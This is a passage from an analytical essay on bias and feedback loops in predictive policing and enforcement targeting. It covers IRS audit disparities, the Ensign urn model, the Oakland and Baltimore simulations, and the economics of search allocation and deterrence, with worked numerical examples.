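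In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Brantingham expects officers' prejudice to distort crime records in two directions. An officer prejudiced against a victim will tend to downgrade the crime, which lowers the area's score and leads to too little policing. An officer prejudiced against a suspect will tend to upgrade it, which raises the score and leads to too much. He thinks downgrading is more common, because police learn of most crimes from victims.

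He tested such errors on PredPol's model using 620 simulated crimes. Removing crimes at random made little difference until about 20% were gone, while adding crimes became a concern above 5%. Semsar and colleagues misreport his 5% threshold as 10%.

These results are less reassuring than they seem. Even with perfect data, the model's estimates varied considerably from one simulated run to the next, and this variation hid the effect of the errors. A developer who looked only at the fitted model could therefore miss the loss of nearly a fifth of an area's crimes. Brantingham also acknowledges that random errors are unrealistic, that errors concentrated on clusters of crimes might have quite different effects, and that areas near the cut-off for patrols are the most sensitive to errors.

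Together, the two studies imply that uneven gaps in the data distort the ranking more than large ones. If 20% of crimes go unrecorded in every district, the ranking stays roughly the same. But if 20% go unrecorded in a district with 100 crimes and none do in its neighbour with 90, the neighbour moves ahead, and the fitted model shows no sign of the error. A force should therefore worry more about differences in recording rates between the places it is ranking than about its overall rate.

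Measuring those differences requires information from outside police files. Victim surveys are the obvious source because they cover crimes that people never reported, but they have too few respondents to score individual streets. They are better suited to estimating reporting rates for whole districts, which can then be used to adjust the label. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a cheaper check, which compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much crime went unreported.

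Hospital and ambulance records of violent injuries don't depend on the victim's trust in the police. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that analysts can find stable hotspots of violence by combining these records with police data. This seems better than using hospital data alone, which may show where the ambulance took someone but not where the attack happened.

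### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax

The best evidence on how a label affects different groups comes from tax audits. Tax authorities audit some people at random, so researchers can find out what audits based on a different label would have found. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. It found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't know anyone's race.

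The researchers didn't know taxpayers' race either, so they calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The lower figure comes from weighting each return by this probability, and the higher one from regressing audits on it. The first method should understate the gap and the second should overstate it. A check against North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported this.

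About 70% of the gap comes from Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit being audited at a higher rate than other claimants. The credit is a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is much larger for those with children. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits of claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

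Software selects most of these audits, and its main programme looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. To test whether this label was responsible, Elzayn and colleagues turned to nearly 72,000 random audits, in which examiners had checked almost every line of the return. They ranked the credit claimants in this sample by different labels and recorded whom the IRS would have audited under each, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. The table gives the more cautious of their two estimates:

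| Claimants the IRS would audit first | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Predicting overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the real audit rates, which suggests that the IRS's confidential system does something similar. Predicting all underreported tax reverses the gap in those rates.

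This is because the two labels capture different mistakes. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year, so a man who supports his unmarried partner's child doesn't qualify. Examiners found wrongly claimed dependants on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Lower marriage rates among Black Americans are probably one cause of this difference. Wrongly claimed dependants dominate the credit label, since 80% of the returns with the largest overclaims contained one.

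A wrongly claimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, which in 2014 was $6,143 for a family with three or more children, but hidden business income has no such limit. The largest amounts of underreported tax are therefore mainly owed by business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the top 1% of these underreporters.

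The label explains only part of the gap. Selecting by predicted overclaims produces a wider gap than selecting by actual overclaims, so prediction errors must fall unevenly too. One possible cause is that birth certificates for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack the father's name, which makes it harder for the software to confirm that a man is the parent.

Switching to total underreported tax would make audits much more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70, against $23.09 for other claimants. The share of audits that go to claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, raising the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. But the average amount uncovered would also rise, from $5,952 to $10,164. Spending about $310 more per audit would therefore uncover about $4,200 more in tax, though the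 IRS would not collect all of it. In the short run, the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants because its examiners' time is limited.

One could defend the old label by arguing that paying out public money wrongly is worse than failing to collect it. This view is legitimate, but it is a policy judgement, and Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise incorrect credit claims over other underreporting.

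In September 2023, the IRS commissioner told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency would substantially reduce its postal audits of people claiming this and similar credits. The IRS also said it would study whether it could audit business income and deductions by post, which would make it less expensive to audit those instead. Auditing fewer credit claimants should narrow the gap in percentage points. But if the IRS selects the remaining audits by the same label, a Black claimant will still be almost three times as likely as another claimant to be audited.

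### Predicting victims instead of offenders

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months, an outcome that is not measured by arrests. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot in that period, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

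Being shot is a much better label than being arrested for a shooting. A gunshot victim is very likely to end up in hospital, and so in police records, whether or not anyone finds the shooter. But the inputs still include arrests, so the model can't score people who have had no contact with the police. Black male victims are more likely than other victims to have had enough contact for a prediction, so the victims the model misses are disproportionately from other groups.

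The label also affects which responses to a high score make sense. Of the top 500, about 435 were not shot, and being shot was not wrongdoing by the other 65. It would be hard to justify surveillance or a police raid for any of them on the basis of a high score. An offer of work and therapy, as in the READI Chicago trial, does little harm to someone who turns out not to have needed it.

Predicting that someone will be a victim doesn't guarantee that police will respond by protecting them, though. Chicago put likely shooters and likely victims on the same list. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, police came to the door of a man named McDaniel because he was one of roughly 400 people on it, although he had no violent record and no recent contact with police.

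Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to rate uses of AI in policing. All four groups that assessed profiling likely offenders called it unacceptable. Of the five that assessed predicting victims, three would allow it with rigorous checks and two rejected it. One worry was that people see Black women as less vulnerable, which would bias the records of victims. This bias matters more for domestic abuse than for shootings, because a bullet wound is evidence of the crime, while a victim of abuse often depends on an officer believing her.

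Participants also noted that successful protection looks like a mistaken prediction. If a job offer keeps a man from being shot, his record shows a high score and no shooting. A model retrained on that record would rate people like him as safe, unless it also has data on who received help.

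## Correcting for data that police activity creates

Some police records exist only because officers were present, however carefully a force chooses its label. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, reports that after New York City's police began to focus on minor public offences in the early 1990s, their yearly arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Over roughly the same period, such arrests by the transit police fell from 499 to 57, while those by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. Changes in marijuana use can't plausibly explain these shifts, so a model trained on the arrests would have learned where the police had decided to look.

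*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why PredPol's earthquake model has trouble with data that police activity creates. Seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake enters the data wherever it happens. But police officers are only in a few places at a time, and the model's output determines which places those are.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues proved how this produces a feedback loop, using a model with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. It works like this:

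1. Each morning, draw a ball at random. A red ball sends the officer to area A and a black ball to area B. Put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers an incident, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat the next day with the fuller urn.

The urn stands for the crime database. The proportion of black balls is both the system's estimate of B's share of the crime and the chance that B gets the patrol.

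Suppose the officer discovers an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the officer visits both areas equally often, and 52.4% of the new balls are black, which matches B's share of the crime. But if 52.4% of patrols then go to B, black balls make up 54.8% of the next batch, because B has more crime and also gets more visits. At every stage, the ratio of black to red among the new balls is 1.1 times the ratio of patrols. In the long run B gets every patrol, although it has only slightly more crime than A.

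The shift towards B can be very slow, though, because balls never leave the urn and each new one matters less than the last. For B to go from half of the patrols to 90%, its number of balls would have to grow about 31 billion-fold. Patrols shift much faster if the system discards old incidents. If a force retrained its model every January on only the previous year's discoveries, the ratio of B's patrols to A's would grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, and B would reach 90% after about 23 years. If B had twice as much crime as A, this would take only about three years. The loop is therefore a much more urgent problem when crime rates differ widely.

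When the two areas have identical crime rates, chance decides the outcome, and nothing in the data pulls the split back towards equality. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any split, including 90 to 10. If it starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones, perhaps because officers used to prefer A, then A will on average keep getting 75% of patrols forever.

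### Adding reports from the public

Most databases also contain reported incidents, which arrive whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues added these to the urn, with the weights $w_d$ for discovered and $w_r$ for reported incidents. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the crime rates and $p$ the share of patrols that goes to A. The share stops changing when A's share of new balls equals its share of patrols:

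$$p = \frac{\lambda_A (w_r + w_d\, p)}{\lambda_A (w_r + w_d\, p) + \lambda_B \left(w_r + w_d (1-p)\right)}$$

For two areas of Oakland, California, the rates are 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. With equal weights of 0.5, the equation becomes $0.87p^2 + 5.64p - 3.69 = 0$, which gives $p = 0.599$. Area A therefore ends up with 59.9% of patrols, whereas policing in proportion to crime would give it 56.7%. Solving the equation for other weights shows how quickly the gap grows as reports become scarcer:

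| Weight of reported incidents | Area A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 0% | 100% |

Even a few reports prevent a complete runaway, and the urn's starting balance no longer affects its final balance. Car theft belongs near the top of the table and drug possession at the bottom.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data comes from the simulation that first turned opinion against PredPol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac describe it in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they built an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

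Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published model on the police data for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

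This part of the simulation has no feedback, because the model only reproduces the pattern of past arrests. To introduce feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the model sent them, and added the extra incidents to the data. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the rest then kept widening. Because the 20% is an assumption, this result shows the direction of the feedback effect but not how fast it would grow in a real city.

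Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both authors worked. One objection is that people don't always take drugs at home, so the map of users' homes may not match the map of offences. She replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Her reply is only partly convincing, because police can arrest people for possession wherever they carry drugs, and young Black men who use marijuana are more likely than young white men who use it to buy it in public. Still, it's hard to believe that buying habits could explain a 200-fold difference.

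Another objection to Lum and Isaac's study is that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. They had a good reason to choose drugs, since a health survey gave them something to compare the police data with. But the feedback loop is strongest for that kind of offence, so their results are a poor guide to how a burglary model would behave.

### Discarding some of what police find

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to keep a discovered incident with a probability that falls as patrols in that area rise. In the urn, when the officer finds something in A, a red ball goes in with probability $1-p$, which is B's share of patrols. An incident in B counts with probability $p$. The expected additions per day are then:

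$$\text{A: } p \times \lambda_A \times (1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-p) \times \lambda_B \times p$$

Both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which cancels, so comparing them amounts to comparing $\lambda_A$ with $\lambda_B$. The new data therefore reflects the crime rates, however patrols are currently allocated.

Suppose area A gets 800 of 1,000 patrols and area B gets 200, and officers in both areas find an incident on 10% of patrols. They record 80 incidents in A and 20 in B, which makes A appear to have four times as much crime. Keeping 20% of A's incidents and 80% of B's leaves 16 from each area.

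The correction applies only to discovered incidents, and the system keeps every incident the public reports. In the Oakland example, this lowers A's share from 59.9% to 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports alone can weaken the feedback loop but not remove it. Because the correction changes only what goes into the database, a force can apply it without knowing how its vendor's model works.

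Discarding 68 of 100 incidents wastes data. A force could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols. In this example, 80 divided by 0.8 and 20 divided by 0.2 both give 100. Survey statisticians similarly give extra weight to people whom interviewers seldom reach.

### What the correction needs

The force has to know how likely each area was to get a patrol. Patrol plans are a poor guide to this because officers answer calls, make detours and take breaks. Vehicle location data would be better. If the plan in the last example gave A 60% of patrols but officers actually spent 80% of their time there, the correction would keep 32 incidents from A and 12 from B, so A would appear to have 73% of the crime when it really has half.

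Every area also needs some chance of a visit. If a force patrols only the 20 highest-scoring areas, the area in 21st place has no discovered incidents to weight, so its crime rate can't be estimated. Very rare visits make the estimate unreliable. If B gets 10 patrols in 1,000, officers there will find about one incident, which then counts as 100, so a second chance find would double B's apparent crime rate. A force could deal with this by sending a small share of its patrols, say 5%, to areas picked at random.

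The correction treats reported incidents as an accurate measure of crime, so it needs people to report crime at the same rate everywhere, and to keep doing so as patrols change. Unequal reporting can skew the ranking even without feedback, as the simulation of Bogotá showed. Reporting also responds to the police. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If the same relationship held between neighbourhoods, a system using only reported incidents would give the first Oakland area about 58% of patrols instead of 56.7%, so this effect looks small. Officers' conduct may matter more than their number. After police in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have, which would have registered as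 a fall in crime in a model trained on those calls.

The urn model also assumes that doubling the visits doubles the discoveries. But officers patrolling the same street will often notice the same offence. If each officer independently has a 50% chance of noticing any given offence, one officer finds about 50 of 100 offences, while four find about 94 between them. Dividing 94 by four gives about 23, so the heavily patrolled street appears to have less than half as much crime as an identical street with one officer.

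Patrols may also prevent offences. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) points out that crimes people planned and then abandoned never enter the data. In its model, each place has a hidden threshold of patrolling that would-be offenders respond to. Ensign and colleagues' urn model leaves out deterrence because its crime rates are fixed. Where patrols deter people, even perfectly corrected data measures crime with the patrols in place, which could be much lower than it would be without them.

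### Runaway by what standard?

The urn model assumes that policing should be in proportion to crime, which not everyone would accept. If a force wants to discover as many incidents as possible, its best allocation is to send every patrol to B, which is where the urn ends up. At rates of 10% and 11%, 1,000 patrols in B would find 110 incidents, while dividing them in proportion to crime would find about 105.

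*Bias in algorithms* (2022), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, uses the proportional standard, defining overpolicing as a disproportionate police presence relative to the true crime rate and underpolicing as the reverse. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) instead defines fairness as giving offenders similar chances of discovery across groups. If police search people at random, this requires patrols in proportion to population, regardless of how much crime each group commits. So if A has three times as many residents as B, A should get 75% of patrols under this standard, about 48% under the proportional standard, and none if the aim is to find the most incidents.

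Whether the final allocation is a failure therefore depends on the objective. But the loop also produces a false estimate, which is a problem under any objective. When the urn is nearly all black, the database places nearly all the crime in B, which really has 52.4% of it. If the council uses the same figures to decide where to put street lighting or victim support, A will get almost nothing.

The defence also depends on the loop directing patrols to the area with the most crime, which may not happen for a long time. In the urn with 30 red balls and 10 black ones, if B has the higher crime rate, 11% against 10%, black balls would on average catch up only after their number had grown about 177,000-fold. Even the force that retrains its model every January on the previous year's discoveries would need about 12 years. Until then, it would send most of its patrols to the area with less crime,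 which is wrong both for a force that wants proportional policing and for one that wants as many discoveries as possible.

It seems best to treat estimation and allocation as separate problems. A force can correct its data and still concentrate its patrols, as long as it keeps enough of them elsewhere to notice when crime moves.

### A simulated year in Baltimore

A simulation with two areas and one officer is much simpler than a real city. Semsar and colleagues ran a larger one using police records from Baltimore, and compared PredPol's model with ordinary hot spots policing. They represented hot spots policing with two maps that spread each past crime over the surrounding area, one using the past month's crimes and the other using at least a year's.

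The simulation covers 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day, the software assigns officers to neighbourhoods, where each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime. The next day's forecast uses the old records plus the crimes that officers detected or the public reported. The eight settings combine 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a reporting rate of zero or 40%. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

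PredPol did better than its reputation would suggest. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in six of them, measured by comparing each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. But it tended to get worse over time. This table gives the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation:

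| Inequality | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On most measures, inequality also grew fastest under PredPol, although the racial gap in police share usually grew fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tested PredPol for three months might therefore choose it and later regret it. A plausible explanation is that PredPol responds strongly to recent incidents, including those its own patrols have just discovered, while the one-year map dilutes them with older records.

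In every simulated setting where a racial gap narrowed, police had started out concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and were shifting towards the other. Semsar and colleagues expect that the gap could have widened again in the opposite direction if the simulation had run longer.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data covered. With data on aggravated assaults, nine of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were Black, the exception being Downtown. With data on all crimes, eight of the ten were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. This contradicts the common assumption that predictive policing always works against Black neighbourhoods, although they still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

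However, "over-policed" here means having a larger share of police than of *recorded* crime. The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of offences. If officers had spent years recording every minor offence in Sandtown-Winchester and ignoring the same behaviour in Canton, a system that copied this pattern would count as fair. The simulation also assumes that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate and that patrols never deter anyone. It is useful for comparing how the three systems respond to the same data, but not for judging whether that data was fair.

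### How much police find elsewhere

Nobody knows how many offences police miss, but running a simulation under many different assumptions can show which of them matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) did this for several systems, including a model from the same family as PredPol's. In the simulation of that model, officers went to the 50 highest-scoring cells on a map of synthetic crimes. The researchers varied the share of incidents that police discover in and around hotspots (80% to 100%), the share they discover elsewhere (20% to 50%), and how far the effect of a hotspot patrol extends. They ran 2,304 simulations across 105 combinations of these settings.

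They measured unfairness by how unevenly the predicted hotspots fell across districts, after allowing for differences between the districts. On average, unfairness rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end, so a fairness check at launch would have found very little. The discovery rate outside hotspots explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, the rate inside hotspots about 5%, and the reach of a patrol almost none.

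These percentages partly reflect the ranges that She and colleagues chose. They let the discovery rate vary by a factor of 2.5 outside hotspots but only 1.25 inside them, so the rate outside could affect the results more. They also didn't check the simulation against a real city. But the result agrees with the urn model, in which the estimates go wrong because too little information comes from places that police seldom visit.

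Fairer settings led to fewer discovered incidents overall. Starting from the setting with the most discoveries, a small drop in incidents discovered brought a large gain in fairness, but the last small gain in fairness required a large drop. This is a good argument for reserving some patrols, but not too many, for quiet areas.

### Is the data or the model at fault?

Researchers disagree about what causes the loop. In HRDAG's FAQs, Lum argues that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from Oakland's records, so the problem is the data. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) sets out to show that a model can create a biased loop even from unbiased data.

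One simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was truly more crime-prone than another. The police database contained about 30% of these crimes at the start. Each day PredPol's model scored the cells, and the chance that police would record a crime rose with the cell's score. Cells that happened to have a few extra crimes early on got more police, whose records then kept those cells' scores high. In some versions the resulting hotspots were visible by day 10.

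The published method has no top-ten patrol rule, so Semsar and colleagues' objection that such a rule created these hotspots fails. Recording rises gradually with the score, from no increase in cells scoring far below the average to the maximum increase in cells scoring far above it.

Another of their objections is much stronger. Chapman and colleagues also ran the model without letting police activity affect the records, and no hotspots appeared. The model correctly treated the random crimes as background. Hotspots also failed to form when the public reported more crime and police presence added less to the records. If PredPol's model created the pattern by itself, it should have done so in these tests too. Chapman and colleagues themselves conclude that the loop comes from sending police where the model recommends. Their test on more realistic data was inconclusive because there were too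 few crimes per cell. (They describe that data as typical of Kent, but took it from Hackney, which is in London.)

The loop needs both records that depend on where police go and a system that sends police where those records show crime. Chapman and colleagues' experiment shows that random fluctuations can start it without any history of prejudice, so a force can't rule out the problem by showing that its old data was unbiased. Simple models can also develop the problem, as the Baltimore maps did. The choice of model still affects how fast the loop grows, so replacing PredPol with a map based on a longer history might slow it. But as long as discovered incidents enter the data uncorrected, the new system will still learn partly from its own patrols.

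## Choosing where to act: most offences found or most offences prevented

A police force with perfectly corrected data would know how much offending to expect in every street and group. To decide where to send its officers, it would also need to know the *deterrence response*, which is how much offending falls in a group or place when enforcement there rises. A map of past crime doesn't show this response. Some people will offend whatever the police do, while others will stop once they stand a reasonable chance of getting caught.

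An agency can choose between three allocation rules:

- Act where risk is highest, as police in Los Angeles did when they patrolled PredPol's 20 top-scoring squares.
- Act where the hit rate is highest, and move on when it drops below what officers could get elsewhere.
- Act where each additional search, patrol or inspection reduces offending the most.

### Two groups and 1,000 searches

Suppose police are looking for knives in two groups of 1,000 people. They can make 1,000 searches, at most one per person, and a search always finds a knife if there is one. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of each group that police search, the shares of people carrying a knife are (with invented numbers):

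$$\text{Group A: } 0.20 - 0.05\,s_A \qquad\qquad \text{Group B: } 0.16 - 0.12\,s_B$$

Without any searches, 200 people in A and 160 in B would carry knives. A has the higher risk, but each search prevents 0.05 offences in A and 0.12 in B.

Officers who search the group with the higher hit rate start with A. As they search more of A, fewer people in A carry knives, and after 800 searches its hit rate has fallen to 16%, the same as B's. They then divide the remaining 200 searches so that the two rates stay equal, and both end at 15.3%.

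| Rule | Searches in A | Searches in B | Offences committed | Offences found | Offences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 1,000 | 0 | 310 | 150 | 160 |
| Highest hit rate | 941 | 59 | 306 | 153 | 153 |
| Largest response | 0 | 1,000 | **240** | 40 | 200 |

(A planner who controlled every search could find slightly more knives, 155, by making 824 of the searches in A.)

Searching only B prevents 66 more offences than equalising hit rates, but only 4% of searches succeed, so it looks like a failure to anyone who counts the offences found. Chalfin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real US cities. When cities hired more officers, serious crime and arrests for it both fell.

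The plan that prevents the most offences has police search everyone in B, the group that offends less. Of the 1,000 people searched, 960 have no knife, while nobody in A is searched even though one in five carries one. The total number of fruitless searches is only 113 higher than with equal hit rates, but all of them fall on B. A cap on how often police may search any one group would rule this plan out. The plan is so extreme partly because the example assumes a linear effect, so the thousandth search of B deters as much as the first. If each extra search deterred less than the one before, the best plan would probably include some searches of A.

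Which plan is best also depends on whether finding an offence prevents its harm. If police take a knife before its owner uses it, only the knives they miss can still do harm. Searching only B misses 200 knives, more than either of the other plans. Police miss the fewest, 135, when they make 618 searches in A and 382 in B. For offences that have already done their harm when police discover them, the number committed is the better measure.

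### Equal hit rates as a sign of fair policing

Much of the theory behind the hit-rate rule comes from a dispute about racial profiling. Between January 1995 and September 1996, 80% of the motorists state police searched on Interstate 95 in Maryland were Black, compared with 18% of the motorists on the road. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) asked whether unprejudiced police could have produced this gap.

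In their model, officers try to maximise the number of offenders they find minus the effort of searching, and drivers weigh the chance of a search when deciding whether to carry drugs. If one group has a higher hit rate, officers search it more, so fewer of its members carry drugs, until the hit rates are equal, though search rates can still be very different. A prejudiced officer acts as if searching one group took less effort, and keeps searching it even when its hit rate is lower. The sign of prejudice is therefore a lower hit rate, however often police search the group.

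Knowles and colleagues applied this test to almost 1,600 searches over four years. Officers found drugs on 34% of the Black motorists they searched, 32% of the white motorists and 11% of the Hispanic motorists. The researchers concluded that the data was consistent with no prejudice against Black motorists, but suggested prejudice against Hispanic ones. However, only 97 of the searches involved Hispanic motorists. The test also counted any amount of drugs as a hit, and the few Hispanic motorists who had drugs seemed to be carrying much larger quantities. Officers looking for big seizures may therefore have had a reason to search Hispanic motorists that the test does not account for.

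Average hit rates can also mislead. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs. If everyone they search in one group has exactly a 10% chance, while in another group half have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, the hit rates will be 10% and 30%, even though the officers applied the same standard to both groups. The model avoids this problem by assuming that drivers adjust their behaviour until everyone in a group is equally likely to carry drugs, which is a strong assumption about real drivers.

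An early draft of the paper described police as efficient when they were unprejudiced and tried to maximise successful searches. It treated fairness, defined as equal search rates for otherwise similar drivers of different races, as reducing efficiency. A later draft concluded that colour-blind searching could sometimes be more efficient. This is true in the knife example, at least if the aim is to reduce offending. Searching 500 people in each group leaves 275 offences, compared with 306 when hit rates are equal.

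### Should police minimise crime instead?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objected to the model's assumption about what police want. He argued that police should be trying to reduce crime, and that profiling can increase total crime if the profiled group responds less to policing than everyone else does. Dominitz and Knowles sympathise with this objection in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (2005), even though Knowles co-wrote the earlier paper. They also cite a proof by Nicola Persico, another co-author of that paper, that the search policy with the best hit rate can maximise crime.

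Unprejudiced police who wanted to minimise crime would look at the effect of the next search. If it would prevent more offences in B than in A, they should move a search from A to B, and keep doing so until the two effects are equal. Writing $f_A(s_A)$ and $f_B(s_B)$ for the groups' offending rates at their current search rates, the condition for any plan that searches some but not all of each group is:

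$$f_A'(s_A) = f_B'(s_B)$$

This makes the slopes equal but does not restrict the offending rates, so hit rates could differ in either direction. If police in the knife example searched nearly all of B and a handful of people in A, they would find knives on about 4% of people in B and 20% in A. The Maryland test would indicate prejudice against B, even though the police were only trying to prevent as many offences as possible.

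Dominitz and Knowles show that hit rates can still be evidence of prejudice. If the group with more crime also responds less to searches, and some technical conditions hold, unprejudiced police trying to minimise crime would never search that group more often than another and find less. Under those conditions, a higher search rate combined with a lower hit rate would be evidence of prejudice. This combination is fairly common in American data. In Missouri in 2001, for example, searches succeeded for 22% of white motorists, 15% of Black motorists and 11% of Hispanic motorists. A force could defend itself by showing that the group it searches more often responds more strongly to searches, but few forces have measured this.

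Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, is less interested in detecting prejudice than in what a planner should do. For each group, his planner chooses the search rate $t$ that minimises the social cost per person:

$$a\,p(t)\,(1-t) + b\,p(t)\,t + c\,t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the offending rate at that search rate, $a$ is the harm of a completed offence, $b$ is the net cost of punishing an offender, and $c$ is the cost of a search. The formula assumes that a search stops the offence before it does any harm. The officers in the Maryland model have $a = 0$ and a negative $b$, so they ignore the harm of crime and count each punishment as a gain.

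Suppose $a = 10$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, again invented values. If 20% of a group offend whatever the police do, a search saves 8 units one time in five, or 1.6 on average. This is less than the search costs, so police should not search the group. Now suppose that in a less crime-prone group, 16% offend when there are no searches, and offending falls steadily to zero as police move towards searching everyone. The first searches save 1.28 each by intercepting offences and another 1.6 by deterring them. Police should search about 34% of this group, after which too few people offend to justify more searches.

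The calculation requires the whole curve $p(t)$, and a force that has always searched 10% of a group knows only one point on it. Manski assumes that the planner knows this point and that more searching never increases offending. These assumptions rule out some search rates, because an alternative would be better whatever the true curve is. To choose among the rest, the planner could pick the rate with the smallest worst-case cost, or the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible choice. Manski finds both criteria reasonable, but they lead to different search rates. He also warns that his formula includes no preference for treating groups equally.

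The disagreement is therefore partly about how to use hit rates. They may help to reveal prejudice, under assumptions that a court could examine. But Harcourt, Dominitz and Knowles, and Manski all give good reasons not to allocate searches by hit rate, since none of the arguments for the prejudice test shows that equal hit rates minimise crime.

### Choosing targets in secret

Deterrence depends on what people expect police to do. *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing* (Ichihashi, 2023) models a police force that can learn, at no cost, as much as it likes about how much each person would gain from crime. The force wants both to deter crime and to catch offenders, but it cannot carry out enough searches to deter everyone.

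If the force gathers this information secretly, almost everybody commits a crime. Suppose some people obeyed the law because they feared a search. The police could secretly identify them and search known offenders instead, which would catch more criminals without changing anyone's behaviour, since nobody would see the switch. But people can work out that police have this incentive, so those who would otherwise obey the law realise that the police won't search them, and they offend too.

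If people can see what the police have learned about them, the force does best by limiting what it learns. It should learn exactly how much the less tempted people would gain from offending, but mix the most tempted people in with them so that it can't tell who the most tempted are. Searches then still fall on people who might obey the law, which deters them from offending.

For example, let the gain from crime be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let getting caught cost 2, and let police search 20% of people. These numbers give the following results:

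| What police know | Share of people who offend |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so they search at random | 60% |
| Whatever they choose to find out in secret | 100% |
| The best limited information, gathered openly | 20% |

Random searches deter everyone who would gain less than 0.4 from offending, because a 20% chance of losing 2 is an expected loss of 0.4. With the same number of searches, the force can do much better or much worse than random, depending on what it knows and whether people can see what it knows.

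Real police don't have free and perfect information, and most people would probably not turn to crime just because an algorithm rated them harmless. The result also depends on police placing some value on catches, since otherwise they would have no reason to make the secret switch. Still, it shows that secrecy can weaken deterrence, a drawback separate from any harm to privacy. The US Border Patrol units that secretly analyse data on drivers to decide whom local police should stop may catch more smugglers, but drivers who don't know what attracts a stop have no particular reason to avoid doing it. Ichihashi notes that the model applies equally to places, with police secretly learning which locations offer the best opportunities for crime.

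### What American police seem to maximise

Stashko (2023), in *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?*, tested which aim better describes police in US cities. She worked out what each aim would imply for police spending and racial gaps in arrest rates, then compared the predictions with FBI data. The data fitted arrest maximisation but not crime minimisation.

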